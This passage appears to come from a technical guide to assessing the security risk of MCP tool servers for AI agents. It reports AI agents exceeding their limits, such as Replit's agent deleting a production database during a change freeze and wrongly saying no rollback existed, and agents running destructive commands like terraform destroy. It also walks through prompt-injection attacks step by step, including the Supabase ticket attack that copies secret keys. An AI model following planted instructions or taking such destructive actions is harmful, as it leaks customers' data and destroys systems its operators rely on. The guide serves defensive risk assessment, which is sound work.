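Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of language models, says an agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, reads text from people who may be hostile, and has a way to send data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Such theft is possible because a language model can't reliably tell its user's instructions from instructions that someone else has planted in a document.

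Two of the support server's tools are enough to meet all three conditions:

| Tool | Untrusted text | Private data | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `post_reply` | No | No | Yes |
| `run_report` | No | No | No |

Suppose the customer in ticket 4127 adds a line telling the agent to include the full text of ticket 4126 in its reply. An employee asks the agent what the customer wants. The agent reads ticket 4127, follows the customer's instruction, reads ticket 4126 and posts its contents to the customer. The role `support-tools` has permission to read both tickets, and both tools work as intended.

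The company could limit `read_ticket` to tickets from the customer who opened the current one, so that the agent has no other customer's data to send. The server's code has to enforce this limit with an identity that comes from the support application, because a planted instruction could change a customer name that the model supplied as an argument. Limiting `post_reply` to the same customer wouldn't help, because that customer is the attacker. Alternatively, the company could have an employee read each reply before it goes out.

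In October 2025, the technology company Meta published a related guideline, the "Agents Rule of Two". It advises that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, Meta recommends supervision, such as human approval. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes as well as messages. An agent with only `read_ticket` and `run_report` would pass Willison's test because it can't send anything to an outsider, but it would fail Meta's because a planted instruction could start the report at a bad time. Meta's rule is therefore better for finding possible damage, while Willison's is more specific to theft.

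Both tests apply to a session, since users often combine tools from several servers. An agent might read a web page through one server, open a private file through another and send an email through a third, though none of the three would fail the test alone.

A host could apply the test automatically by treating a session as suspect once the agent has read outside text, then asking for approval before any tool sends data. MCP's four labels don't contain enough information for this. In March 2026, five proposals for new or related labels were open, including one from GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitive data. With this approval rule, someone would have to approve nearly every reply the support agent sends, because nearly every session begins with a customer's ticket.

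### The Supabase demonstration

In mid-2025, the security company General Analysis targeted the tool server of Supabase, a database hosting company, and showed how one general tool can meet all three conditions.

General Analysis built a small customer support system on Supabase and filled it with invented data. The database had row-level security, which limits the rows each user can see. A developer's coding assistant, Cursor, connected to the database through Supabase's MCP server with the `service_role` credential, which bypasses those limits.

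The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker opened a support ticket. Its text told the assistant to read a table called `integration_tokens`, which held secret keys, and to add the contents to the ticket as a new message.
2. The developer asked Cursor to show the latest open tickets.
3. The assistant read the ticket, followed the instruction and used SQL to copy the keys into the ticket's messages.
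4. The attacker reloaded the ticket and read the keys.

The attacker never had access to the table, and nobody broke into Supabase's server. The assistant's SQL tool provided both the outsider's text and the private data. It also provided a way to leak that data, because an ordinary database write can put data where an outsider can read it. An assessor who looks only for email and web tools would miss this, so assessors also need to check who can read what each tool writes.

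General Analysis demonstrated this attack in a project made for the purpose, and did not report that anyone had stolen data from a real Supabase customer this way. The demonstration proves that the attack worked with a real product and a configuration that a developer could plausibly use.

Read-only access would have stopped the last part of the attack, since the assistant couldn't have written to the ticket. But the assistant could still have read the keys, and another tool in the same session could have sent them out. A login without access to `integration_tokens` would have protected the keys in both cases.

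### How common the parts of a chain are

Zhao and colleagues looked for the same three abilities in 1,360 public servers with 12,230 tools. Of these servers, 370 (27.2%) had at least one tool that an attacker could use for part of a chain. Most of the 370 supplied only one part, so 27.2% is not the share of servers through which an attacker could steal data.

| Ability | Tools | Servers |
|---|---|---|
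| Bring in outside text | 487 | 128 |
| Read private data | 406 | 155 |
| Send data out | 190 | 96 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |

The researchers confirmed these abilities by running tools one at a time. They inferred that tools from different servers could form chains and then ran ten chains, mostly with popular tools. Nine combined several servers, and one used a single Microsoft 365 server that could read and send email. In each trial, Cursor fetched content containing a planted instruction, and the researchers checked whether private data arrived at an address they controlled.

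Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once in ten trials, and 36 of the 100 trials succeeded. The chain that never leaked data combined a web scraper, a work planner and a tool for naming music collections. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model is less likely to follow a planted instruction when the tools have little to do with one another. The results varied greatly between models.

Cursor ran every call without asking for approval, so the trials show what can happen when nobody intervenes. They don't measure how often it would happen in ordinary use, where a person might notice a strange email before it goes out.

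The 27.2% may be too low for servers with cloud credentials, because many of the servers the researchers couldn't fully test needed an account with an outside service. Of the 62 cloud servers in the study, 12 could read private data, six could send data out and one could bring in outside text. A cloud server is therefore more likely to be the source of the stolen data than of the planted instruction, which may come from an email or web server in the same session.

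### Pynt's estimate for ten servers

In July 2025, Pynt (2025), a company that sells security products for software interfaces, published a much higher estimate. It examined 281 MCP servers and reported that 9% both took input from untrusted sources and had a sensitive ability, such as running code or using files. Pynt called this the "exploitation risk" and put it at 92% for ten servers together.

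If each server had an independent 9% chance of being exploitable, the chance that at least one of ten was exploitable would be 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%. Pynt's figure is higher because it also includes sets in which one server takes untrusted input and another has the sensitive ability. That is reasonable because an agent can pass text from one server to another.

According to *MCP Poses Security Risks*, an article on the study, Pynt didn't disclose its formula. However, a simple model reproduces all the published figures. It draws servers at random and counts a set as risky if both traits occur somewhere in it. It also treats Pynt's percentages as separate groups: 9% of servers have both traits, another 13% have only untrusted input, another 72% have only a sensitive ability, and the remaining 6% have neither. For n servers, this gives:

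```
risk = 1 − 0.78ⁿ − 0.19ⁿ + 0.06ⁿ
```

Here 0.78 is the share of servers without untrusted input, and 0.19 is the share without a sensitive ability. The last term corrects for sets with neither trait, which the formula would otherwise subtract twice.

Counting the 9% as a separate group is probably a mistake. Pynt's announcement describes them as servers that combine the other two traits, so they should already be part of the 13% and the 72%. With that correction, the share of servers without untrusted input rises to 87%, and the risk for ten servers falls to 75%.

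| Servers | Pynt's figure | Independent 9% risks | Separate groups | Overlapping groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 17% | 36% | 22% |
| 3 | 52% | 25% | 52% | 33% |
| 5 | 71% | 38% | 71% | 50% |
| 10 | 92% | 61% | 92% | 75% |

Even the corrected figure measures only the share of randomly chosen sets that contain both traits. The chance of an attack also depends on whether someone plants an instruction, the model follows it and a person approves the calls. Companies also don't choose servers at random. A team that needs to process email, for example, will probably install a server that reads outside text.

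The definitions matter just as much, because Pynt counts any sensitive ability, including basic file operations, while Zhao and colleagues looked for the three abilities needed to steal data. The same random draw, applied to their counts, gives all three abilities in only about one in five sets of ten servers. That share may be too low because they couldn't fully test some servers, and it leaves out attacks that damage data without stealing it.

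PolicyLayer makes a similar calculation for a single ability. It reports that 43% of servers have a tool that destroys data or executes commands, so five servers chosen independently would include at least one such tool 94% of the time. The 94% figure measures only whether such a tool is present, regardless of whether untrusted text reaches the agent.

A company with an inventory doesn't need these averages, because it can check the tools in each agent's session directly. The support agent meets all three of Willison's conditions with one server, while an agent with ten servers that only read internal manuals may meet none.

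## How likely misuse is

An agent that meets all three of Willison's conditions can run for years without leaking anything, because a leak also requires someone to plant an instruction and the model to follow it. Prompt injection is one of six causes of misuse that an assessor can check, and each depends on the server and its surroundings.

| Cause | Facts that raise its likelihood | Facts that lower it |
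|---|---|---|
| Agent error | Many calls a day; tools that delete or overwrite; two tools with the same name | Narrow tools; separate accounts for testing and production |
| Prompt injection | Outsiders write text that the agent reads, and can keep trying | Text from known authors only; a model that resists planted instructions |
| Server open to strangers | A public address; no check of callers | A private network; a token on every request |
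| Flaw in the server | Arguments that reach a command line or a web request; an old version | Reviewed code; quick updates |
| Stolen credential | Long-term keys in files | Temporary credentials that work only from expected networks |
| Malicious or hijacked server | An unknown author; automatic updates | A reviewed copy with a fixed version |

### Agent error

OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model. This is a reason to prefer Astra, but the ratio doesn't show how often either model behaves this way.

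A company can estimate how often its own agent makes harmful calls by replaying old tasks in a test account. If the agent handles 1,000 old tickets without a harmful call, the true rate could still be about 0.3%. When no harmful calls are seen, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is roughly three divided by the number of trials. At 20,000 tickets a year, that rate would mean about 60 harmful calls.

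Some errors come from the host rather than the model. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, connected Cursor to two servers that each had a tool called `send_email`. Cursor called the first one in its list, regardless of which one the model chose. Cursor's developers acknowledged the behaviour and classified it as a functional issue. An assessor can check the inventory for duplicate tool names. The support agent has only three tools, all with different names. Its most likely serious error is a reply containing the wrong customer's details.

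### Prompt injection in tests

Developers report prompt injection tests in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. A direct attack comes from the person typing to the model, while an indirect attack is hidden in something the agent reads, such as a web page or a ticket. Indirect attacks are the main concern for a tool server. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for resisting direct attacks in October 2026 and 97.13% for resisting indirect ones. If these scores are the share of attacks resisted, about one in 35 indirect attacks succeeded.

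| Model and date | Setting | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | Indirect attacks | One overall score | 2.87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Indirect attacks | Average over tests | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August 2026 | Indirect attacks | Average over tests | 2.94% |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, same test | Coding | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
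| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |

The GPT-5.6 figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 figures from the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), and the Opus 4.6 figures from the news site VentureBeat. Each developer designs its own tests, so readers can't use the table to rank OpenAI's models against Anthropic's. On 17 November, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the successor to GPT-6 Sol. An assessor should use the card for the model version that the agent runs.

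Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a constrained coding environment, but most attacks succeeded when it used a graphical interface. The setting therefore matters at least as much as the model, and a coding result is weak evidence of how well an agent that reads customers' messages would resist attacks.

More attempts raise an attacker's chance of success, but by less than they would if each attempt were independent. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of succeeding, the attacker's overall chance would pass 78.6% by the eighth attempt. The tests allowed 200 attempts to reach that rate, so some scenarios were probably easy to attack and others very hard.

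The meaning of an attack success rate also depends on whether it is measured per attempt or per scenario. If 0.41% were the share of single attempts that succeeded, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of at least one success. If it were the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, that chance would be 0.41%.

External tests of tool use are less reassuring. The security company Reco hid an instruction in a note on a customer record and gave the record to an agent running on Fable 5. The agent had instructions to treat such notes as data and never obey them, but it still ran the requested query and looked up an unrelated company's deals. One successful attack isn't enough to estimate a success rate, but the set-up is very similar to the support agent's.

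*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* gives success rates for 792 hostile prompts aimed at 130 tools. Without any defence, 56.6% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 63.9% of cases. The model was GPT-4o, which is far behind current ones, so the results for the defences are more useful. When the model had to reconsider each call before making it, the success rate per attempt fell to 2.2%. Adding specific warnings to the tool descriptions lowered it further, to 0.04%. All the prompts were hostile, so the test doesn't measure how many legitimate calls these defences would block.

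### Why a test rate is not a yearly probability

A test rate assumes that an attack takes place. The yearly probability also depends on how many attacks arrive. If p is the chance that one planted instruction succeeds and n is the number that reach the agent in a year, the chance of at least one success is:

```
P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ
```

With GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% as p, the result depends almost entirely on n:

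| Planted instructions a year | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 100 | 95% |

The value of n depends on who can write to the agent and what they might gain, so no system card can provide it. At the invented company, anyone with a customer account can open a ticket, so n is probably above zero. With the same model, n would be much lower for an agent that reads only internal manuals.

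The formula also treats attempts as independent, but the Opus 4.6 results suggest that they aren't. Repeating one failed instruction a hundred times is much less dangerous than trying a hundred different ones, but an attacker who sees the agent's replies can learn from each failure. It therefore helps to limit how many tickets one customer can open and to look for planted instructions that the agent ignored.

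The value of p needs adjusting too. Test attackers are often more skilled than an ordinary customer, so the published rate is too high for most real attempts. A test may also count an attack as successful when the model makes a forbidden call, but the call can only do harm if the tools and the role allow it.

### Servers that strangers can call

A stranger who can call a server directly doesn't need to trick an agent. TrendAI's *Update on Exposed MCP Servers* reports two internet scans by the security company Trend Micro. The first, in July 2025, found 492 servers with neither client authentication nor encryption. The second found 1,467 exposed servers, including 70 with a tool called `execute_sql`. *May 2026* (Saleme, 2026) dates the update to 28 April 2026 and adds that 74% of the servers ran in one of four large clouds. The second scan may be older than the update, since TrendAI places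 it only a few months after the first.

A newer scan, Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet*, found many more, with 12,520 reachable MCP services on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Censys, which sells data about internet-connected systems, had started looking for MCP only on 24 April, so much of the rise probably came from its scanner finding servers that already existed. SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025) reports that the risk company Bitsight found roughly 1,000 servers without authorization in December 2025. These totals depend heavily on the method of counting, so they don't give a reliable growth rate.

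Of the 12,520 services Censys found, 11,379 listed at least one tool to its scanner, which had no relationship with their owners. Judging by the tool names, 1,056 offered database access, 687 offered control of a system and 145 managed cloud infrastructure. Censys didn't call any of the tools, so it couldn't tell how many would have worked for a stranger. Some of the services were probably decoys, including one that appeared to offer a company's production settings and keys.

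Attackers are looking for such servers. *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials* (Santander Pelaez, 2026) examined 14 days of logs from a small web host that ran no MCP server. It found that 49 addresses, or three to four a day, had sent the host a correctly formed MCP greeting. By contrast, *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025) reports that GreyNoise, a monitoring company, put decoy MCP servers online in late 2025 and saw no attacks specific to MCP. Interest may have grown between the two studies, but one host and a few decoys are too little evidence to establish a trend.

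The greetings in the 2026 logs are searches, not break-ins, but they give good reason to assume that strangers will find an open public server within days or weeks. Whether they then misuse it depends on what its tools offer. The support server is on a private network, so a stranger would first need to get into that network.

### How a flaw in the server leads to its role

Trend Micro also found flaws in two unofficial servers, one for AWS and one for Microsoft's Azure cloud. The flaws scored 9.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws. CVSS doesn't measure how likely anyone is to exploit a flaw. TrendAI writes that attackers are now targeting cloud servers of this kind, but its evidence consists of its own discoveries and invented scenarios.

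An attacker can use such a flaw to reach the cloud account in three steps. First, the attacker supplies an argument that the server's code passes to a command line without checking it, so the attacker's command runs on the server's machine. Second, that command requests the role's temporary credentials from the metadata service, as the server itself does, or reads keys from a configuration file. Third, the attacker uses these credentials or keys to sign requests to the cloud, which the provider would normally accept because the signatures are valid.

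A private network doesn't fully block this attack route. If the agent fills in the argument, a planted instruction can make it pass the attacker's text to a server that the attacker can't contact.

A related flaw lets an outsider choose a web address for the server to fetch. If the server fetches the metadata service's address, it may return the role's credentials. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, relays a researcher's account that Google, JPMorgan, the French state's digital agency and an Indonesian city all fixed a flaw of this type in their MCP servers. A well-resourced author therefore doesn't guarantee that a server is free of such flaws. Santander Pelaez recommends requiring the newer version of AWS's metadata service, which blocks this kind of request but doesn't stop an attacker who can already run commands on the machine.

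*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities* examined 53 reported flaws in 45 MCP servers, 27 of which allowed command injection. Repairs came an average of 37 days after the public report. A server with one such flaw a year would therefore spend about a tenth of the year with a publicly known weakness, even if its users installed every update immediately. Flaws that were still unrepaired when the study ended had been public for 92 days on average, so their final average will be longer.

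Repairs can also fail. Four of the 41 that the researchers checked left the flaw exploitable. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) describes a recent case in Langflow, a program for building AI workflows. An earlier repair had shortened the life of the login tokens that Langflow gave to anonymous visitors, but Langflow still gave them out, and each carried full administrator rights. IBM disclosed the flaw on 28 October 2026.

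For the support server, the assessor would check whether the ticket number in `read_ticket` is ever passed to a command line, how old the server's software is, and who watches for reports of flaws in that software.

### Stolen credentials

Trend Micro examined the code of more than 19,000 MCP servers and found that 48% recommend keeping secrets in plain text, in `.env` files or JSON settings. This figure doesn't measure how many users do so. Some may ignore the advice and store their secrets properly, but many people follow a project's set-up instructions exactly.

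The scanners in Santander Pelaez's logs were looking for such files. They requested paths like `/.cursor/mcp.json`, which a web server would return if a developer had accidentally published a whole project folder. They also checked whether credential files existed before downloading them, which saves effort when searching a very large number of hosts.

Developers sometimes publish keys in sample configurations. Li and Gao searched 5,659 of these on the registry mcp.so and found nine access tokens for GitHub, the code-hosting site. Five still worked in July 2025, and anyone who copied one could have changed the owner's server. When the researchers repeated the search after reporting the problem, they found only one token, which had expired.

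The support server gets temporary credentials from its machine, so there is no cloud key stored in a file that someone could steal. The password to the database copy stays valid for longer, so a thief would have more time to use it, and the assessor should ask when the company last changed it.

### Malicious and hijacked servers

Li and Gao collected 67,057 server entries from six registries in June and July 2025. Their program could analyse the code of about 31,000 entries, all from four of the registries, and flagged 833 servers (2.7%) as vulnerable. A hand check of 41 flagged servers confirmed that 37 were vulnerable. The flagged servers have careless code and are not known to be malicious, but an attacker could still exploit them.

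An attacker can hijack a registry entry without any flaw in the server's code by registering the GitHub account name in its link. The researchers found 212 entries whose owners had deleted their GitHub accounts, leaving the names free for anyone to register. Another 304 pointed to accounts that the owners had renamed. GitHub redirects visitors from the old name to the new one until somebody else takes the old name. Together, these entries make up about 1% of those in the four registries. An assessor can test for both problems by looking up the account in each server's link.

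The program also flagged 18 servers for suspicious tool descriptions, but most were teaching demonstrations. Censys found one server openly labeled as harmful, Complete-Malicious-MCP-Server. A real attacker would be more discreet, so these low counts are weak evidence that malicious servers are rare. Registries may not catch them either. *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Ox Security found no vetting by the marketplaces it studied.

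Once a user connects a malicious server, its author has a good chance of steering the agent. Li and Gao built a test server that returned a false error message about a missing parameter. In all ten combinations of host and model, the message led the model to misuse one of the host's own tools, such as its file reader, in at least four of five runs. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The company avoids most of this risk by running its own copy of the ticket server, provided that it reviews updates before installing them.

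### What human approval stops

Approval works best against a call that is visibly wrong, such as a request to delete a table when the user asked for a summary. It does nothing against a stolen credential or a server takeover, because the attacker then sends requests without going through the agent. Some injection attacks also involve no approval prompt. Cross cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could expose data without any action by the user.

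Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* warns that overly trusting users may approve destructive actions without checking them. It gives no rate, but an example shows why users might stop checking. Suppose that ten of the company's 20,000 tickets a year contain planted instructions, that the agent follows 2.87% of them, and that it asks for approval before reading each ticket and before replying. Staff would then see 40,000 prompts a year. About one in 140,000 would be harmful, or one every three and a half years, so staff who approved every prompt without reading it would almost always be right.

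The prompt may also hide important details of a call. In one of Li and Gao's tests, a malicious tool's description contained an instruction to send all email to the attacker. The model then entered the attacker's address as the recipient when it called an email tool from another, harmless server. Three of the four hosts hid the details of calls by default, so the user saw only that the email had been sent.

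A standing approval removes the human check altogether. In Ox Security's test, one "always allow" for a harmless file also gave a malicious server access to a sensitive file. A newer model than the one Ox used might refuse the second request, but Muncaster reports that Anthropic's reply to Ox described the model's detection of malicious content as a best-effort measure, "not a security boundary". An assessor should therefore count any tool with a standing approval as having no human check.

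The company could make approval more effective by asking staff to approve only `post_reply` calls and showing them the full text and recipient. It could measure how well this works by occasionally inserting a harmless fake, such as a reply containing an invented customer's details, and counting how often staff reject it.

### Setting a probability with few incidents

When incidents are too few to count, an assessor can estimate a range. *Hunt Them All*, by Oliveira and Fiser, is a good example of the method and of how it can go wrong. They used AI agents to search about 19,000 MCP code repositories and were left with just over 15,000 suspected flaws. They took a random sample of 2,287, had a second model reduce it to 438, and confirmed 93 by hand. Since 93 is 4.1% of 2,287, they estimated that about 770 of the 19,000 repositories are exploitable, with a range of 600 to 1,650. The upper end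 mainly allows for real flaws that the second model wrongly discarded.

Oliveira and Fiser rightly state their sources of uncertainty separately, but they apply 4.1%, a share of suspected flaws, to repositories. This mismatch could make their range wrong. Applying 4.1% to 15,000 suspected flaws gives about 610 real ones. The 93 confirmed flaws came from 68 repositories, which suggests at most about 450 vulnerable repositories, or 2.3%, before any allowance for missed flaws.

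For the support agent, the assessor could estimate three quantities: the number of planted instructions a year (n), the chance that the agent follows one (p), and the chance that the person approving the reply misses it (m). Their product is the expected number of leaks a year. If leaks occur independently, the chance of at least one is:

```
P = 1 − e^(−n × p × m)
```

The values below are invented. With all three inputs at their middle values, the yearly probability of misuse is 14%. The last column shows how that probability varies when only one input changes.

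| Quantity | Low | Middle | High | Yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions a year (n) | 2 | 10 | 50 | 3% to 53% |
| Chance that the agent follows one (p) | 1% | 3% | 10% | 5% to 39% |
| Chance that the reviewer misses it (m) | 20% | 50% | 90% | 6% to 24% |

The most uncertain figure is the number of planted instructions, so the company would learn more by searching its old tickets for them than by testing the model again.

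When values can't be measured, people who know the system have to estimate them. They should write down their estimates separately before discussing them, so that the first or most senior speaker doesn't influence the others. An estimated count, such as how many tickets a year will contain planted instructions, is easier to check later than a rating of "high". Each person should give a low and a high value, and if their answers differ widely, the assessment should use a wider range instead of an average.

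Near misses can then improve the estimate. Suppose the company searches three months of tickets and finds five planted instructions, all of which the agent ignored. The assessor can treat the original guess of ten a year as one instruction seen in a tenth of a year. Adding the new data gives six in 0.35 years, or about 17 a year. The guess that 3% of attempts succeed can likewise be treated as three successes in 100 attempts. Adding the five failures gives three in 105, or 2.9%.

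```
Before:  1 − e^(−10 × 0.030 × 0.5)  = 14%
After:   1 − e^(−17 × 0.029 × 0.5)  = 22%
```

The estimate rises even though no attack succeeded, because five failed attacks are better evidence of how often people attack than of how well the agent resists. The weight given to the original guesses is a matter of judgement, and an assessor who was more confident in them would adjust them less in response to the new data. The company also has to search equally hard each time, because a better detector could find twice as many planted instructions even if the number of attacks had not changed.

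## How much damage the reached systems make possible

The 22% yearly probability for the support agent covers leaks of any severity. The company might only have to apologize for leaking a ticket about a late parcel, while a leak of the whole customer database could bring legal claims and drive customers away. An assessor estimates the loss by working out what would happen if someone misused each resource in the server's direct and indirect reach.

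### Five kinds of loss

| Loss | What mainly determines its size | Can a backup reverse it? | Main source at the invented company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Sensitivity of the data and number of people it concerns | No | Copy of the customer database |
| Alteration | How long false data goes unnoticed | Partly | Production database |
| Destruction | Age of the newest surviving copy | Yes, except for data newer than the copy | Production database |
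| Outage | What depends on the service, and time to restore it | No, but it can shorten the outage | Production database |
| Running up costs | Price of an hour's use and hours until someone stops it | No | Repeated runs of `nightly-report` |

Access to a system can allow serious damage of one kind and little or none of another. Read access to the copy of the customer database exposes every customer in it, but deleting the copy would do little harm because production has the same data. The `report-runner` role can't read the production database, so an attacker couldn't use it to disclose the data, but could use it to overwrite every row. Overwriting would destroy the data as thoroughly as deletion, even though the role has no permission to delete.

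*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study for the data security company Cyera, sorts public reports of harm by AI systems. Its counts include 65 cases of deletion, 30 of disruption, 23 of silent damage to data, 22 of exposure and 19 of financial loss. These counts are a poor guide to how often each kind of harm happens, because people notice and talk about a deleted database, while a leaked secret may never become public. The study also reports 344 verified cases, but its categories add up to 218.

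In one of the financial cases, a coding agent kept retrying a step and spent $4,200 in three hours. At that rate, a 60-hour loop over a weekend would cost $84,000. The study also lists three incidents with bills of $47,000 each. Because the amounts are identical, it may have counted one story more than once.

### Sensitivity and production status

Many companies sort their data into classes, such as public, internal, confidential and restricted. The data's owner usually assigns the class, and a scanning program can check it by searching samples for patterns such as card numbers. Scanners do worse with free text such as support tickets, where customers may mention an illness or paste a password, so the ticket store may need a higher class than its column names suggest. A stored password is as sensitive as the systems it gives access to. The number of people in a dataset is a more useful measure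 of volume than the number of rows, since one customer can have thousands of rows.

Companies usually record production status in an environment tag, a label on a cloud resource such as `environment = production`. Tags can be missing or wrong because people forget to add them, copy them from another resource, or put a test system into service without updating its tag. An assessor should treat an untagged resource as production until its owner shows otherwise. If a resource is tagged as a test system, the assessor can check connection logs to see whether live services use it.

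A single tag also can't describe the copy of the customer database. "Test" might be the correct tag, because no live service uses the copy and losing it would cause no outage. But the data is real, so a leak from the copy would be as bad as one from production. The assessor needs one field for whether a live service uses a system and another for whether the system holds real data.

A "production" label can also overstate the loss. In July 2026, a developer gave Claude Code broad access to a live Supabase database. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which sounds like a harmless comparison, and gave the live database's address for the "shadow database", a scratch database that the Prisma software empties before use. The command wiped every table. The AI Incident Database's *Prisma* lists the case as the reset of a production database. But according to Adversa AI's *Nine AI coding agent incidents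 that ended with deleted data*, the developer described a low-stakes test project and restored everything within hours.

Wrong tags do more harm when access policies depend on them. Compare two rules:

```
Allow deletion unless the environment tag is "production"
Allow deletion only if the environment tag is "test"
```

A rule that blocks an agent from deleting databases tagged "production" still lets it delete a production database that nobody has tagged. Allowing it to delete only databases tagged "test" prevents this. Neither rule helps if the agent's role can change tags, because an attacker could relabel the database before deleting it. Separate accounts for production and testing are safer, since a credential for one normally gives no access to the other.

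### What depends on the system

A service catalogue, if the company keeps one, lists which services use which databases. Connection logs are a good check on it, though a month of logs won't show a job that runs once a year.

The length of an outage is a poor measure of harm unless we also know which system went down. The Decoder relays a Financial Times report that engineers let AWS's coding agent Kiro make changes in December 2025, that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and that a customer-facing system was down for 13 hours. Amazon blames a misconfigured role, not AI, and calls the interruption brief without giving its length. It says the problem affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. If both accounts are right about these details, 13 hours without Cost Explorer did little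 harm, while an hour without a region's storage service could do far more.

The dispute over the cause matters less to an assessor, because an agent can choose a destructive action and also have a role that should never have allowed it.

### Whether the company can undo it

Recovery has two measures. The recovery point is the age of the newest usable copy, so a company with nightly backups can lose up to a day's data. The recovery time is how long it takes to get the service running again. Companies often set targets for both, but only a timed restore shows whether they can meet them. Google Cloud tells customers they are responsible for turning on and configuring data recovery, so an assessor can't infer from a product's feature list that a backup exists.

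The assessor also has to find out whether the backups would survive the same misuse. Deleting a database sometimes deletes its backups automatically. If it doesn't, the role may still have permission to delete them separately, which the assessor can check from the role's effective permissions. Neither role at the invented company can delete backups, so an attacker who took over the server could ruin the production database but not its backups. A backup in another account, under a credential the server can't reach, is safer still.

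### How soon someone notices and stops it

Monitoring lets the repair of a deleted database start sooner, but it can't reverse the deletion. Leaks, false records and running costs get worse until someone stops them, so the loss is roughly the damage per hour times the number of hours they continue. AWS advises customers to set alarms for deletions and changes to production resources. A company can measure its detection time by staging a harmless but unusual change and timing the response.

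A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance found that detecting and responding to incidents involving AI agents takes hours or even days. The survey was commissioned by Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents. The result is too vague to use in an estimate for a particular company.

Slow detection can also make backups useless. If a company keeps its backups for seven days and discovers false records after ten, every remaining backup contains them.

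### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent 12 days trying out the coding agent of Replit, which hosts the applications its users build. During a freeze on changes, the agent deleted a production database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It isn't clear which credential the agent used. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an "agent in development deleted data from the production database", so the boundary between development and production had failed or didn't exist.

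According to Fortune (2025), the agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. Lemkin tried it anyway and got the data back. Fortune describes this as a manual recovery, but Lemkin's posts, as reproduced by LatestLY, say that Replit's own rollback worked. According to NDTV, Masad said that users could restore a backup with one click, and promised a refund and a post-mortem. Replit then began separating development and production databases.

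The loss was small because a backup existed, although the agent had said there was none. An agent's answer about recovery therefore can't replace a test. Adversa AI adds that the agent also invented a database of 4,000 fictional people. Restoring the backup might not remove those records if they were created before it was made.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

The operator of DataTalks.Club, which runs data engineering courses, wanted to move another website to AWS. Claude Code advised keeping it separate from the course platform, according to alexeyondata's *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, but the operator combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

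The operator managed both sites with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources and lists them in a "state file". The file was on the operator's old computer, so Terraform found no record of the existing systems and began to build duplicates. The operator stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, the operator copied over an archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production systems. It then ran `terraform destroy`, which removed everything on the list.

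The deletion removed the database, network, servers and every database snapshot the operator could see. The lost data included two and a half years of coursework, and one table had 1,943,200 rows. The post doesn't name the credential, but it had enough access to delete all of this. AWS confirmed that the request was to delete everything, then found a snapshot the operator couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Getting a quick answer required a support plan that added about 10% to the operator's AWS bill.

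Nobody disputes these facts, though they come from the operator's own post. The last nightly backup it mentions ran at 2 am, about 21 hours before the deletion. If AWS restored that backup, a day's submissions might be missing, but the post reports no such loss.

The operator now keeps backups outside Terraform. Every night, a program restores the latest backup to a new database, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and counts the rows in one table. This shows that the backup can be restored, but not that all the data is correct. The operator also turned on deletion protection, which makes AWS refuse to delete the database until someone turns it off. That should stop most accidents, but not an attacker whose role has permission to turn it off.

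### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental businesses. Its founder gives one account of the incident (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), and its hosting company, Railway, gives another (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

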